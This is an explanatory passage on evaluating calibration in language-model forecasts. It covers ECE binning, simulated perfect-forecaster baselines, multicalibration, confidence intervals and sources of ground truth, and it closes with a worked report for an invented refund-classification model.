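Researchers have found that bins with equal numbers of forecasts give less biased estimates of calibration error than bins of equal width. Using fewer bins reduces the noise, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out within a wide bin. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an upper limit on the total bias. This limit is lowest when the number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of test cases, so a test set eight times as large should have about twice as many bins. *V-ECE* (2026) avoids bins by training a classifier to predict the labels from the model's stated probabilities.

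Whatever measure the tester chooses, a simulation can show what a perfect forecaster would score on the same test:

1. Keep the model's stated probabilities and draw an artificial label for each input, as if every probability were correct.
2. Calculate the ECE with the same bins and groups as in the real test.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and find the value that 95% of the simulated ECEs stay below.

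An ECE above that value is evidence of miscalibration. For the ambiguous group, the simulation has to use only that group's inputs.

The baseline matters even more for multicalibration, where the tester looks for the largest error among many groups. Dai and colleagues could test this measure directly because they know p* for every case in *ProbabilityBench*. They used 53 groups in peer review and 45 in credit risk, each divided into ten bins. The true probabilities have a multicalibration error of exactly zero, but their estimated error was positive at every sample size. Chance alone can produce such an error. In 50 separate groups of 100 messages with p* near 0.6, a perfect forecaster's gap is about 0.04 in a typical group, but the largest of the 50 gaps will usually be around 0.12.

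The measure was still useful for comparisons. Its estimates approached the right values as the samples grew, and the base-rate forecaster scored clearly worse on it than a simple statistical model trained on 1,000 examples.

Estimates of a dataset's ambiguity can be wrong too. Dai and colleagues tested two methods that estimate the Bayes error by comparing each case with its nearest neighbours. Even with 4,000 cases, the estimated ranges were often entirely above the true value. A tester who relied on them would blame ambiguity for mistakes that a better model could avoid.

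Results also need confidence intervals. For averages such as the Brier score and the two-label estimate, the usual standard errors work if readers label independently. Reliable intervals for ECE are harder to get. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) show in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* that bootstrap intervals, computed by resampling the test data, miss the true value too often, especially when the calibration error is small. They derive a more reliable interval for a version of ECE based on squared gaps. If this interval includes zero, the test can't distinguish the model from a calibrated one, which may only mean that the test set is small.

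Practical tests are often small. Husain and Saha compared six decision models on 100 logs from an apartment-leasing agent. If ten of those logs were ambiguous, an observed frequency of 0.6 among them would have a standard error of about 0.15.

### Human labels, simulations and real outcomes

The right answers for a test can come from repeated human labels, a simulation or real outcomes.

| Source | What it can show | What it can't show |
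|---|---|---|
| Repeated human labels | How far the model is from the split in a stated population | Whether the majority is right |
| Simulated tasks | The exact distance from p* on every input, and whether a measure works | How the model handles real cases and natural wording |
| Real outcomes | Calibration and score differences on events that matter to users | The distance from p*, because each event happens only once |

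Of these, only human labels directly measure disagreement over what a text means or how to judge it. But the share of each label depends on the instructions and on who the annotators are. Dai and colleagues add that sampling noise in these shares can hide small differences between models.

Simulations let a tester control where the uncertainty comes from. In the peer-review task, the Bayes error is 6.7% when every fact is shown but the chance of a nonzero random adjustment is doubled, and 7.5% when one fact is hidden and there is no adjustment. A tester can therefore compare how a model handles missing information and pure chance at similar levels of difficulty, which real data doesn't allow.

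Real outcomes are the best evidence for events such as cancellations, but *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that information about the outcome can leak into the test and that publishing a forecast can change the outcome, for example in markets. Testing on questions that are unresolved when the model answers reduces the risk of leakage.

Forecasting tests also leave out some kinds of ambiguity. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) uses 8,041 questions built from news events and excludes any that can't be resolved unambiguously. The outcomes are uncertain, but this rule probably removes questions with several readings. Good calibration on such a test is therefore little evidence of good calibration on inputs like the double-charge message.

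Outcomes can still reveal average errors that ambiguity doesn't explain. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, 75.4% of the cancer trials were completed, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 65.8% to 71.4%. DeepSeek gave exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials and had a worse Brier score than the base rate (0.223 against 0.193). Recalibration improved DeepSeek's score to 0.148.

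### A report for an invented model

A company with a large billing department tests a model on 2,000 customer messages. For each message, the model answers "refund" or "no refund" and gives a probability of either 0.95 or 0.80. This is the model's probability that a randomly chosen member of the billing staff, shown only the message, would give the same answer.

For each message, the company picks seven staff members at random to label it independently. It uses five of the labels to classify the message as clear or ambiguous, and the other two to score the model. All five agree on 1,500 messages, which the company calls clear, and the other 500 are ambiguous.

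| Measure | All 2,000 | Clear 1,500 | Ambiguous 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average stated probability | 0.913 | 0.930 | 0.860 |
| Share of scoring labels that match the answer | 0.907 | 0.985 | 0.672 |
| ECE | 0.006 | 0.055 | 0.188 |
| 95% of simulated perfect forecasters stay below | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.023 |
| Brier score | 0.080 | 0.019 | 0.263 |
| Lowest achievable Brier score, from split pairs | 0.055 | 0.012 | 0.184 |
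| Mean squared distance from p* | 0.025 | 0.007 | 0.079 |
| 95% interval for that distance | 0.018–0.032 | 0.005–0.010 | 0.053–0.104 |

The overall ECE of 0.006 is what we would expect from a perfect forecaster. But the model's probabilities average about 5 points too low on clear messages and 19 points too high on ambiguous ones, and both errors are much larger than chance would explain. On the ambiguous messages, the typical distance from p* is √0.079, or 28 points, which is more than the 19-point average error because the model also fails to distinguish ambiguous messages with different values of p*.

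Most of the ambiguous group's Brier score is unavoidable, since 0.184 of the 0.263 comes from disagreement among the staff. A better model could remove the remaining 0.079.

Recalibrating the probabilities wouldn't achieve that, because the model assigns 0.95 both to 1,300 clear messages, where 99% of the scoring labels match its answer, and to 200 ambiguous ones, where 66% do. The company needs a model that can distinguish these two groups, and until it has one, it shouldn't pay refunds automatically based only on a probability of 0.95.
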